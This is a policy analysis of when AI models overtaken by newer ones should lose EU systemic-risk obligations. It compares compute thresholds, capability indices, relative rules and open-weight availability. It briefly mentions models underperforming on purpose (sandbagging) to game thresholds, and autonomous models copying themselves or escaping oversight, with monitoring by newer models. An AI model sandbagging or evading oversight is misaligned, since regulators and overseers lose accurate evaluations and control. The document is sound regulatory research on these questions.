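| Model | Released | Full months in scope, 14-point gap | Full months in scope, one-year rule |
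|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 23 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 14 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 12 | 12 |

GPT-4 would have stayed in scope for much longer because the frontier barely moved in the year after its release. Since time in scope depends on how fast the frontier moves, the choice of trend also matters. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. A 14-point gap takes 21 months to open at the slower rate and 11 months at the faster one.

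GPT-5.1 shows how much a model's status can depend on details. At the start of August 2026 it was 12.9 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, so it was still inside a 14-point band, but only by about a month's progress. Under the one-year rule, the date it leaves the class depends on what counts as a separate model. If GPT-5 counts as one, GPT-5.1 would have left on 7 August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, because GPT-5 scores slightly higher (150.0 against 149.6). If all the GPT-5 versions are one model, Gemini 3 Pro was the model that overtook it, and it would have left on 18 November 2026. The 0.4-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, as Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.1 is 148.6 to 150.8.

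The scores can also change. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so an old score can shift by a few points. Before attaching legal duties to the index, a regulator would have to fix one version of it or say what happens when a recalculation moves a model across the threshold.

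The compute rule and the index rule differ most on efficient models. On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took 6.8 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so under the compute rule the DeepSeek model would lose systemic-risk status 14 to 17 months before GPT-5. If anyone had trained a model with more than 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP by April 2026, the DeepSeek model would have been out of scope at release. The two models are less than a point apart on the index, which is about three weeks of progress.

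Compute also understates how far an old model has fallen behind. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. The leading developers also use four to five times more compute each year, so their "effective compute" grows 24 to 30 times. If the rule counted effective compute, a record-setting model would drop out after eight or nine months instead of 17 to 20. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, because there is no standard way to measure it and outsiders often lack the necessary information.

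Bank regulators use both relative and fixed measures. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores a large bank mainly by its share of worldwide totals for measures such as size and lending to other banks. A score of 130, equivalent to a 1.3% share, normally puts a bank on the list of globally systemic banks. If a bank with a score of 200 stays the same while the totals grow by 60%, its score falls to 125 and it drops off the list. The US Federal Reserve also uses these shares to decide which American banks are globally systemic. To set their extra capital requirements, it calculates a second score with fixed coefficients based on data from 2012 and 2013, and applies whichever result is stricter. A bank that stays the same keeps the same fixed score, however fast other banks grow. An AI model doesn't change once its provider stops updating it, so it will keep its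 systemic-risk status under a fixed measure but eventually lose it under a relative one if other models keep improving.

### How many models each rule would cover

The number of models above a fixed threshold has been growing quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that was officially reported to have passed 10^25 FLOP, and named three others estimated to have done so. A forecast from April 2025 extrapolated existing trends and estimated that there would be 165 released models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306).

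The same forecast gave a much steadier result for a relative threshold, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run. This yearly figure is not directly comparable to the 165, which is a running total. But at the growth rates above, a model can stay within an order of magnitude of the largest run for at most about 20 months, so the relative rule would cover at most about 27 models at a time. The number would probably be far lower, since most models start well below the record.

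The forecast depends on trends continuing. It would be too high if companies ran short of chips or money, or shifted computing power from training models to running them. Brundage and colleagues report that the compute a model uses while answering has become relatively more important, as has reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from feedback. The shift toward reinforcement learning may not reduce the EU's count, because the Commission includes later training in its total. The forecast also covers only released models, and many companies do not disclose how much compute they used.

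There is no official count to check the forecast against, but Epoch AI's index allows a rough comparison, based on capability instead of compute. Of the 53 models on the index released from January to July 2026, 47 were within 14 points of the leader when they came out. That is about three times the number forecast for a full year. The count is higher partly because the index lists smaller and faster versions separately, such as GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, and partly because many developers now get close to the frontier with much less compute. The comparison does not refute the forecast, but it suggests that a relative rule keeps the class small only if it measures compute, or if the regulator draws the capability line much closer to the leader.

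### Whether to raise the fixed threshold

A regulator could get some of the same effect by raising the fixed threshold from time to time. Improvements in efficiency give the regulator reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. If achieving an ability took 10^25 FLOP one year, Epoch AI's estimate implies that it would take about 1.7 × 10^24 the next year and 2.8 × 10^23 the year after. To keep covering models with that ability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold about sixfold every year.

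If the threshold fell in step with gains in efficiency, it would soon cover start-ups and university laboratories, and oversight would become expensive. Heim and Koessler call this a possible dilemma, because a regulator that raises the threshold to spare small developers accepts more risk. They also think the threshold might need to fall no faster than efficiency improves, and perhaps more slowly, since society may get better at defending itself.

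The obvious candidate for a higher threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used for its reporting requirements. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. With fourfold growth each year, that band would have moved up by a factor of almost 30 by December 2026. A threshold meant to catch the leading models of 2024 is now far below the leaders, and raising it to 10^26 FLOP would bring it closer. In the April 2025 forecast, the higher threshold would cover 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, about half as many as the current threshold would cover.

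A higher threshold could miss some of the best models. GPT-5 had the highest score on the index when OpenAI released it in August 2025. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is right, GPT-5 would have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 and been classed as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission had designated it.

Raising the threshold tenfold would also help only temporarily, because the largest training run grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months. The regulator would then face the same decision again. Updating the threshold is slower than an automatic rule, but it lets the regulator consider what it has learned about the models that would lose systemic-risk status.

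### Where rank gives odd results

Suppose the largest training run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a rule covers every model trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, or 5 × 10^25. One company then trains a model with 10^28. The threshold rises to 10^27, and every other model immediately loses systemic-risk status, including a competitor's flagship launched the month before. If the new model is mediocre, the regulator will have exempted the world's best models because of a failed experiment. Ranking models by a capability index would prevent a mediocre model from having this effect, but a real leap in ability would still exempt every competitor.

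Regulators could soften this by measuring distance from the third-largest training run, limiting how far the threshold can move in a year, or keeping models in the class for a minimum period. Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to adjust even a threshold that moves automatically.

If unreleased models count towards the frontier, a company's internal model could end the duties attached to every public model, even though outsiders have never tested it and may not know it exists. This would undermine the argument for rank, which relies on people having gained experience with stronger models. If unreleased models do not count, the official frontier may lag well behind the real one, but this is the safer error because it keeps duties on public models for longer. The regulator could still cover unreleased models under separate rules without counting them towards the frontier.

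Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if progress slowed, a time-based definition would cover very few systems, because few would be better than the best of the year before. A fixed gap would cover more, because models would take longer to fall behind. At the start of April 2024, after a slow year, the one-year rule would have covered only two models on Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, while a 14-point gap would have covered 20. By August 2026, after a period of fast progress, the one-year rule would have covered 48 and the 14-point gap 44, so lawmakers who tested both rules on 2026 data might think the choice hardly mattered.

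Relative thresholds also give providers a reason to release stronger models sooner, because each release brings forward the date on which their older models lose systemic-risk status. This incentive is probably small, since the new model comes with a full set of duties. The release has the same effect on competitors' older models, but competitors cannot plan for it.

Companies usually want high test scores when they launch a model, but a provider hoping to lose systemic-risk status would want low ones. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could choose convenient tests or make a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Cohere is similarly concerned that developers might try to game compute thresholds instead of reducing risk. A regulator could hold a provider to the scores it advertised at launch, but those scores wouldn't reflect later improvements, so the regulator would also need to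 run some tests of its own.

The most serious problem is a model that is behind overall but leads in one dangerous field. A general-purpose model from 2024 that its provider has since trained further on biological data might be 20 points behind on a general index and still give better help with viruses than anything newer. Brundage and colleagues recognise that their definition would miss such a system, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. The Frontier Model Forum's definition could already include it through the alternative test for high-risk capabilities. A separate ranking for each dangerous field would keep the model in the class only until a newer one was far enough ahead in that field, even if the older model could still help someone make the same virus as before.

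## The case that absolute capability decides the harm

A model that can help someone make a dangerous virus keeps that ability when a competitor releases a better model. People who would judge models by absolute capability build their case on this fact. They argue that:

- the harm a model can cause depends on what it can do, or help a person do
- the release of a newer model takes nothing away from the older one
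- the older model can therefore cause as much harm as before
- the Article 55 duties exist to reduce that harm, so they should continue

Few people would dispute that an old model keeps its abilities. The claim that harm depends on ability is easier to challenge, because harm also depends on who uses the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. The conclusion about duties can also fail if the duties no longer reduce the harm by much.

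Published work clearly supports the link between capability and harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call model capabilities "a better proxy for risk than training compute". They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, meaning levels of capability that call for extra safeguards, when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Heim and Koessler also expect more capable models to be riskier, since people can misuse them for worse purposes and will use them where more is at stake. Both papers are mostly about new models, so using them to defend duties for overtaken models extends their arguments.

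Some of the people closest to the European rules lean towards judging a model's risk relative to the frontier. Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter asked the Commission to state that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Under that reading, a danger that was new in 2024 but is now common to dozens of models might no longer count. The experts also suggested exploring thresholds based on capability as well as compute.

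### How an old model's abilities can grow

The argument so far assumes that an overtaken model doesn't change, but people can train it further, write better instructions for it, give it tools or let it work for longer.

Heim and Koessler cite gains equal to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Those figures come partly from a 2023 review of 16 such methods by Davidson and colleagues. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), these methods generally needed less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. The models in that review are long out of date.

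Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applied the same measure to reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in many steps before it answers. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models. Based on that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1, its likely successor, on a test of PhD-level science questions. Other pairs of models and tests gave results between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of around 10. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement.

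If o1 came from the same pre-training run as GPT-4o, the Commission would also count the two as one model, despite their different names.

A model can also do better without further training. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, left the models unchanged but let them process far more tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and submit many answers. They compared the resulting scores with those at a typical budget.

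| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
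| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. The researchers also counted a problem as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. Both choices make the results more favourable than they would be in ordinary use.

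For hacking, that kind of feedback is realistic, because an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results from ten models on 71 cybersecurity exercises. All ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, including o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. An evaluator who tested o3 with a small token budget at launch would have underestimated its ability.

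Newer models can help people improve older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build a harness for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. A harness is software around a model that sends it instructions, divides up its tasks and checks its answers. The researchers gave the strong models 195 sample questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want, then tested the finished harness on 3,900 others. GPT-5.4-mini answered 49% correctly on its own, 76% on average across 57 runs with a harness, and 91% in the best run. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a harness.

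These tests cover one narrow skill, and much of the gain came from ordinary program code that did part of the reasoning. Even so, the result suggests that an old model may become more useful after a new release, not just stay as capable as it was, because someone with access to the new model could use it to help the old one perform better.

The same is true of models that anyone can download. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an existing open-weight model's performance on a set of student hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting point. They used eight GPU-hours of computing, a very small amount, and no help from stronger models. Returns diminished as they used more computing. The exercises were much easier than attacks on well-defended systems, so the study shows that a model can improve with little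 computing but not that this one became dangerous.

### Whether old models can catch up

Heim and Koessler doubt that such improvements let a model "leapfrog" several generations and match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

The newer evidence mostly supports them on how models rank. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher when given large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earliest.

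The distance between models is less stable. Qian and colleagues had the same five builders write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini and for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger Google model. The gap between the two shrank from 27 points to 12. With a harness designed by people, the two scored almost the same, 93.9% and 94.1%, although scores that close to 100% leave little room for a gap. Training compute does not always predict which model is stronger. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model.

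Heim and Koessler's reply gives some support to a rule based on rank, because it suggests that few overtaken models will return to the front. It is a much weaker answer to the argument from absolute capability. If an old model is five points short of being able to help an attacker, a five-point gain makes it dangerous even if the leading model gains ten in the same period. Heim and Koessler themselves say that regulators could leave a margin of about an order of magnitude of compute for future improvements, and they suggest retesting enhanced versions periodically.

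### More users and late discoveries

An old model can become riskier without becoming more capable. Suppose one user in a million seriously tries to misuse it. If a price cut raises the number of users from 10 million to 40 million, the expected number of these users rises from 10 to 40. The Code lists the number of users as a source of systemic risk for this kind of reason.

People also discover faults late. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) reports that companies adapting a model can weaken its safety training at relatively low cost, and sometimes do so by accident. Such a vulnerability may exist from the start but be discovered only after years of use.

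Newer models may draw some would-be attackers away from an older one. But attackers have a reason to keep using the older model if the newer ones have better safeguards and the older one is good enough for their purpose, especially if its provider has stopped looking for faults in it.

### What the safety frameworks measure

Under the Code, providers must define risk tiers for each systemic risk, at least partly by measurable capabilities. Each tier is a level of risk with its own safeguards. A provider might set one tier for models that can help a novice with a known biological weapon and a higher tier for models that can help an expert design a new one. These tiers are absolute, since a model stays in its tier however many better models appear.

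Other parts of the Code do compare models with one another.

| Part of the Code | What the provider compares the model with | Consequence for an overtaken model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Fixed levels of capability | It stays in its tier |
| Regular report updates | The provider's own most capable models | The six-monthly updates can stop |
| Protection against theft | Models that anyone can download | The protection can end if one of them is more capable |
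| "Similarly safe or safer" models | A reference model with acceptable risks | The provider can do less testing and reporting |

None of these provisions ends a model's systemic-risk status. The six-monthly updates depend on the provider's own range of models, so a competitor's release does not affect them. Even after these updates stop, the provider must update its report if the model gains new tools, receives more computing power to work with or is involved in a serious incident.

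The provision on "similarly safe or safer" models comes closest to a rule for overtaken models. If a provider has fully assessed a new model and found its risks acceptable, it can use that model as a reference for an older one with equal or lower scores. It can do this only if no known difference between the two, including in their safeguards, could materially increase the risk. An old model with weak filters would not qualify just because a stronger model with good filters is safe.

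Companies' own frameworks also rely on capability thresholds, but they differ from the Code in what prompts a new assessment, according to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026). Google DeepMind reassesses a model when it completes a round of further training. Anthropic does so after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from further training. None of these triggers depends on another company overtaking the model. They could also miss gains from better software around a model. According to the paper, the companies cover those gains with a fixed safety margin and do not track them over time.

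A fixed margin for later improvements is hard to set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company only 25% for explaining how it allows for them. That company tests its models with tools from "the current ecosystem", which will be out of date a year later. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores combine what a model can do with what the software around it lets it do, so an old score may reflect the tools of 2024 as much as the model.

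### A 2025 threshold applied today

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a testable threshold for cyberattack capability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for developers and does not present it as an ideal policy. The template has a risk tier for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

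A model that met this threshold in late 2025 should still solve about half of the same challenges today if given the same tools. With a larger token budget, it might solve more, and a model that narrowly missed the threshold in 2025 might now pass it.

The threshold can shift, though, because it depends on how long challenges take human experts. If evaluators time experts who work with the AI tools of 2026, a challenge that took eight hours in 2025 may take only one. Challenges that take these experts eight hours would be much harder, and the old model could fail them without having changed. To keep the threshold absolute, a regulator would have to specify which tools the experts may use, or reuse the original challenges.

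An old model's cost relative to human experts can also change, and it usually falls. If the model gets cheaper while experts' pay stays the same, attacks that were too expensive to automate in 2025 may become worthwhile.

METR's reason for the threshold also depends on the date. The template warns that such a model could overwhelm "existing defensive capabilities", but defenses in 2027 may be better or worse than in 2025. The model could therefore still meet the threshold but pose a different level of risk.

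### Why equal capability may not mean equal risk

The main objection to judging models by absolute capability is that risk also depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, how many people are willing and able to misuse it, and how well society copes with attacks and accidents. Heim and Koessler make this argument and conclude that "regulating consistent levels of capability over time may therefore not be warranted". The Code also treats the balance between attackers and defenders as a source of risk in itself.

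The objection is sound, but it is a reason for regulators to check from time to time whether a given capability is still dangerous, not to judge models by rank. A hospital's computer systems do not become safer just because a new model comes out. Conditions can also get worse. If more criminals learn to use AI, for example, an unchanged model would be more dangerous than it was at its release.

Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. A regulator or company first sets the risk threshold, such as a limit on how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. It then works out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit and uses those as the capability threshold. US aviation, for instance, has a risk threshold under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more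 than once in a billion flight-hours. A better aircraft from another manufacturer would not change that limit.

If defences improved, the regulator could raise the capability threshold without changing the acceptable level of risk. Models below the new threshold would lose systemic-risk status, whatever their age. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues want decisions to be based mainly on capability thresholds for now, with risk thresholds informing those decisions but not determining them.

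### Four kinds of harm

How well the argument from absolute capability works depends on the harm in question.

The case for judging models by absolute capability is strongest for biological weapons. A virus does not become harder to make because a better model exists. A single successful attack could be catastrophic, so an older model could still be dangerous even if most attackers moved to newer ones. A model's rank helps regulators decide where to look first for new biological abilities, but it is little help in judging whether an old ability is still dangerous.

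The case is more mixed for software flaws. Defenders can use newer models to find and fix flaws, so an old model may increasingly find only flaws that are already fixed. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, and the old model can still help attack them. Rank matters more for difficult targets. McFadyen and colleagues also examined a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped improving within the token budget, apparently because the later steps were beyond it. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed most of the steps, so it may be able to break into companies that can keep out the older model.

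Mass persuasion depends less on having the best model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that a tenfold increase in scale made a model about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. On that trend, a model a hundred times smaller than another would be only about 3.2 points less persuasive. The study also found that further training could increase persuasiveness more than scale did. An old model with suitable training and a large audience could therefore have more influence than the current leader, and the number of people a model reaches seems a better guide to its danger than its rank.

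The hardest case is a model that acts on its own in ways its developer did not intend. The danger depends partly on absolute abilities, such as planning over long periods or copying itself to another computer. It also depends on how much access people give the model, and an old model may gain access to email, payments or company software years after its release. However, the ability to escape oversight is relative, because it depends on who or what is watching. An overtaken model may become easier to control, but only if companies use newer models to monitor it.

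In each of these cases, a better model reduces the danger only when defenders use it. Such use matters most for software flaws and for models acting on their own. A regulator that wanted to account for this would need to assess the defences as well as the ranking.

### The consequence for small new models

If capability decides the harm, a model's age and size should not matter. A rule based on absolute capability would keep a dangerous model from 2024 in the systemic-risk class, but it would also have to cover a small, cheap model from 2027 with the same capability. This is uncomfortable for anyone who supports the rule but wants it to apply only to a few large companies.

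How soon it would happen depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several fairly low estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halves every eight months, and in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that it falls about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's later estimate, described above, is about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a far higher estimate, based on the least training compute any model had used so far to reach each level of ability. The overall figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

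The table applies these rates to an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP to achieve.

| Fall in the compute needed | Months until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Months until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Half every 8 months | 27 | 53 |
| 4 times a year | 20 | 40 |
| 6 times a year | 15 | 31 |
| 60 times a year | 7 | 14 |

A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would only just meet the Commission's threshold for presuming that a model is general-purpose. On these estimates, that could take between a little over one year and about four and a half years. The calculation assumes that the dangerous ability follows the same trend as general test scores, but it may improve faster or more slowly.

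The AI Act is poorly suited to such models, which would fall below the compute threshold and well behind the most advanced models. Lawmakers would probably have to change the definition in Article 3(64). The regulator would also need a way to find the models, and Heim and Koessler warn that testing is expensive and that proving a model lacks an ability is difficult. A quick, cheap test could easily miss the models that matter.

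A regulator could limit the burden by setting the capability level high enough to exclude ordinary models, including most old ones. It could also let a small developer rely on tests of a similar model, as the Code does. But the developer would need detailed knowledge of that model. The Code assumes a company has such knowledge of its own models, but outsiders rarely have it about a competitor's. Large companies would therefore find this route much easier than universities and start-ups would.

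Some supporters may still want to keep old flagship models in the class and leave out small ones that are equally capable. They could argue that a flagship has more users, or that its provider can better afford safety work. These may be good reasons, but they concern the model's reach and its provider's resources, not the model's absolute capability.

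## When the same capabilities become widely available

Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 five days after GPT-5.1 came out, but people could not yet download a model quite as good as GPT-5.1. Kimi K2 Thinking, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released a week before GPT-5.1, scored about four points lower than GPT-5.1 on Epoch AI's index. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which anyone can download. It scores about two points higher than GPT-5.1 in data that Epoch AI published in May.

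GPT-5.1's general level of ability became freely available five months after a better model overtook it. During those months, most people who wanted its abilities still had to get them from a company that could refuse requests and close accounts.

A capability can also be widely available before anyone overtakes the leading model. If a developer published the parameters of the best model in the world, everyone could have its abilities while it still ranked first. The leading model also has little advantage when older models already perform a task almost perfectly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Today's best digit reader can therefore do almost nothing that an old free one can't.

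When newer models overtake a model, that affects where regulators should look for new dangers, while the wide availability of its capabilities raises the question of whether the duties on that model still prevent any harm.

### The marginal-risk argument

The argument from availability rests on marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to address a different question, whether publishing a model's parameters adds to misuse beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already allow. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took the same approach in its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded each of the risks from closed models, other technology, and open-weight models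 already in circulation.

The comparison with models already in circulation applies fairly directly to overtaken models. Suppose someone wants help breaking into a company's network, and GPT-5.1's safeguards block the request. If that person can download another model that gives equally good help without refusing, the safeguards have only delayed them by an afternoon. The provider spends money and staff time on the Article 55 duties, so the regulator should drop them.

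This reasoning holds only if three things are true. The other model must match the specific ability, which a similar general score does not establish. The wrongdoer must be able and willing to switch to that model. The harm that the duties still prevent must also be too small to justify their burden, which depends heavily on the kind of harm. If safeguards stop 1,000 people a year and 950 of them find the same help elsewhere, the safeguards still stop 50. A regulator might accept 50 more senders of scam emails, but it could not accept 50 more people with help to make a biological weapon, even if nearly all of them would fail.

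Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for this kind of assessment:

- identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
- describe the risk that already exists without open models
- describe the defences that already exist
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk
- consider how easily people could defend against the addition
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

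They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but does not by itself show an increase in risk. Likewise, a provider that points to a lack of evidence of marginal risk has not shown that the risk is low.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But they found a considerable added risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. Open image models let people with no special skills produce such images of a particular person, and some of these models run on a phone. A provider would therefore have to make its case separately for each threat. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot cover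 dangers nobody has thought of yet, which is a problem for old models whose abilities people are still discovering.

### Comparing each model with the last

If regulators compare every model only with what is already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each release raises the risk of a serious cyberattack by 5% over the previous level. Fifteen releases would about double the risk, even though no single release would look alarming. NTIA anticipated part of this problem when it warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

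The comparison can also become circular. An open-weight developer might justify publishing a model by pointing out that several closed models can already do the same things. A closed provider could then ask regulators to lift its duties because an open-weight model matches its own. Each argument looks reasonable when it is made, but by the end a capability that companies once kept behind safeguards is available to everyone without them.

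A regulator could fix the baseline, for instance by comparing every model with what people could do in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the present, including hypothetical ones. A fixed baseline measures how far the total risk has risen, but not how much of the rise one provider could still prevent. The regulator also needs to compare each model with what people can do today to measure that.

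*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal from November 2026, would scale safeguards to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed it. It would also repeat the comparison with other models by requiring new evaluations after certain changes, because a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm a model will do once people have trained it further.

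### If every provider makes the same argument

Suppose ten companies each have a model that can help with the same attack, and all ten models have good safeguards. Each company can truthfully say that nine other models have the same ability. If the regulator accepts this argument from all ten and they drop their safeguards, help with the attack becomes easy to get for the first time.

Closed models under Article 55 duties should not count towards wide availability, however many there are, because a model with safeguards is no substitute for one without them. A wrongdoer whom GPT-5.1 refuses to help gains nothing from nine other models that also refuse. Open-weight models can count, because copies will remain in use whatever the regulator decides.

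Some companies have written a version of the argument into their safety policies. In its revised *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic included a similar footnote in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it has since replaced. If a competitor passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own addition to the risk would be small. In that case it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the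 US government for regulation.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its standards can fall. But if every company followed the same rule, the rest could end up only slightly more protective than the least careful one. A public regulator can avoid this because it sets duties for all providers at once.

### Whether a substitute is good enough

Downloading and running a model is harder than opening a chatbot, since the largest open-weight models need rented servers and someone to set them up. An open-weight model can also be weaker than a closed model with the same public test scores. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public tests.

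In other ways an open-weight model suits a wrongdoer better. No company sees the requests or can close the account, and users can train the safeguards away. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It found that the model's safeguards let it help develop working cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models used for comparison. Open models are also much cheaper to run than closed ones of similar cyber ability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A slightly weaker model with no restrictions may be the better tool for crime, so a regulator should not assume that substitutes are always worse.

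### Why capabilities spread while leaders move ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain both events, being overtaken and being matched, with one cause. Developers get more from each dollar of training over time. They express this as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts money into calculations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts calculations into performance, p, and improves as algorithms get better.

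The money needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A company with the same budget also gets a better model every year, which they call the performance effect.

GPT-3 gives a rough idea of how fast training costs fall. OpenAI's training run cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. That is about a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a laboratory with $1 million could train a capability that costs $100 million today in a little over four years. By then, a company that still spent $100 million could train a model that would cost $10 billion today. The laboratory would have caught up with the old model, but the company would still be spending 100 times as much.

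The leader's advantage can be larger or smaller than this. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than others and keep many of their algorithmic improvements secret, which widens the gap. A performance ceiling narrows it, because the leader has little left to gain while others keep catching up. Anyone who downloads a finished model also avoids the cost of training it, so when a large developer publishes a model's parameters, the access effect takes a day instead of four years. How quickly a capability spreads therefore depends heavily on what a few companies decide to publish.

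### How many months open models are behind

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. On this test, open-weight models were four months behind on average. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the delay was six months.

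The second test seems better for deciding whether to end a provider's duties, since a small chance that an open model is equally good is weak evidence of a substitute. Even six months may be too short, because of the difference on private tests and the fact that the index leaves out unreleased closed models.

Other researchers have used different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of cyber abilities in July 2026, using narrow tasks and longer exercises on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists further results, including one for models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card.

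| Source | What it compared | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | General ability, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
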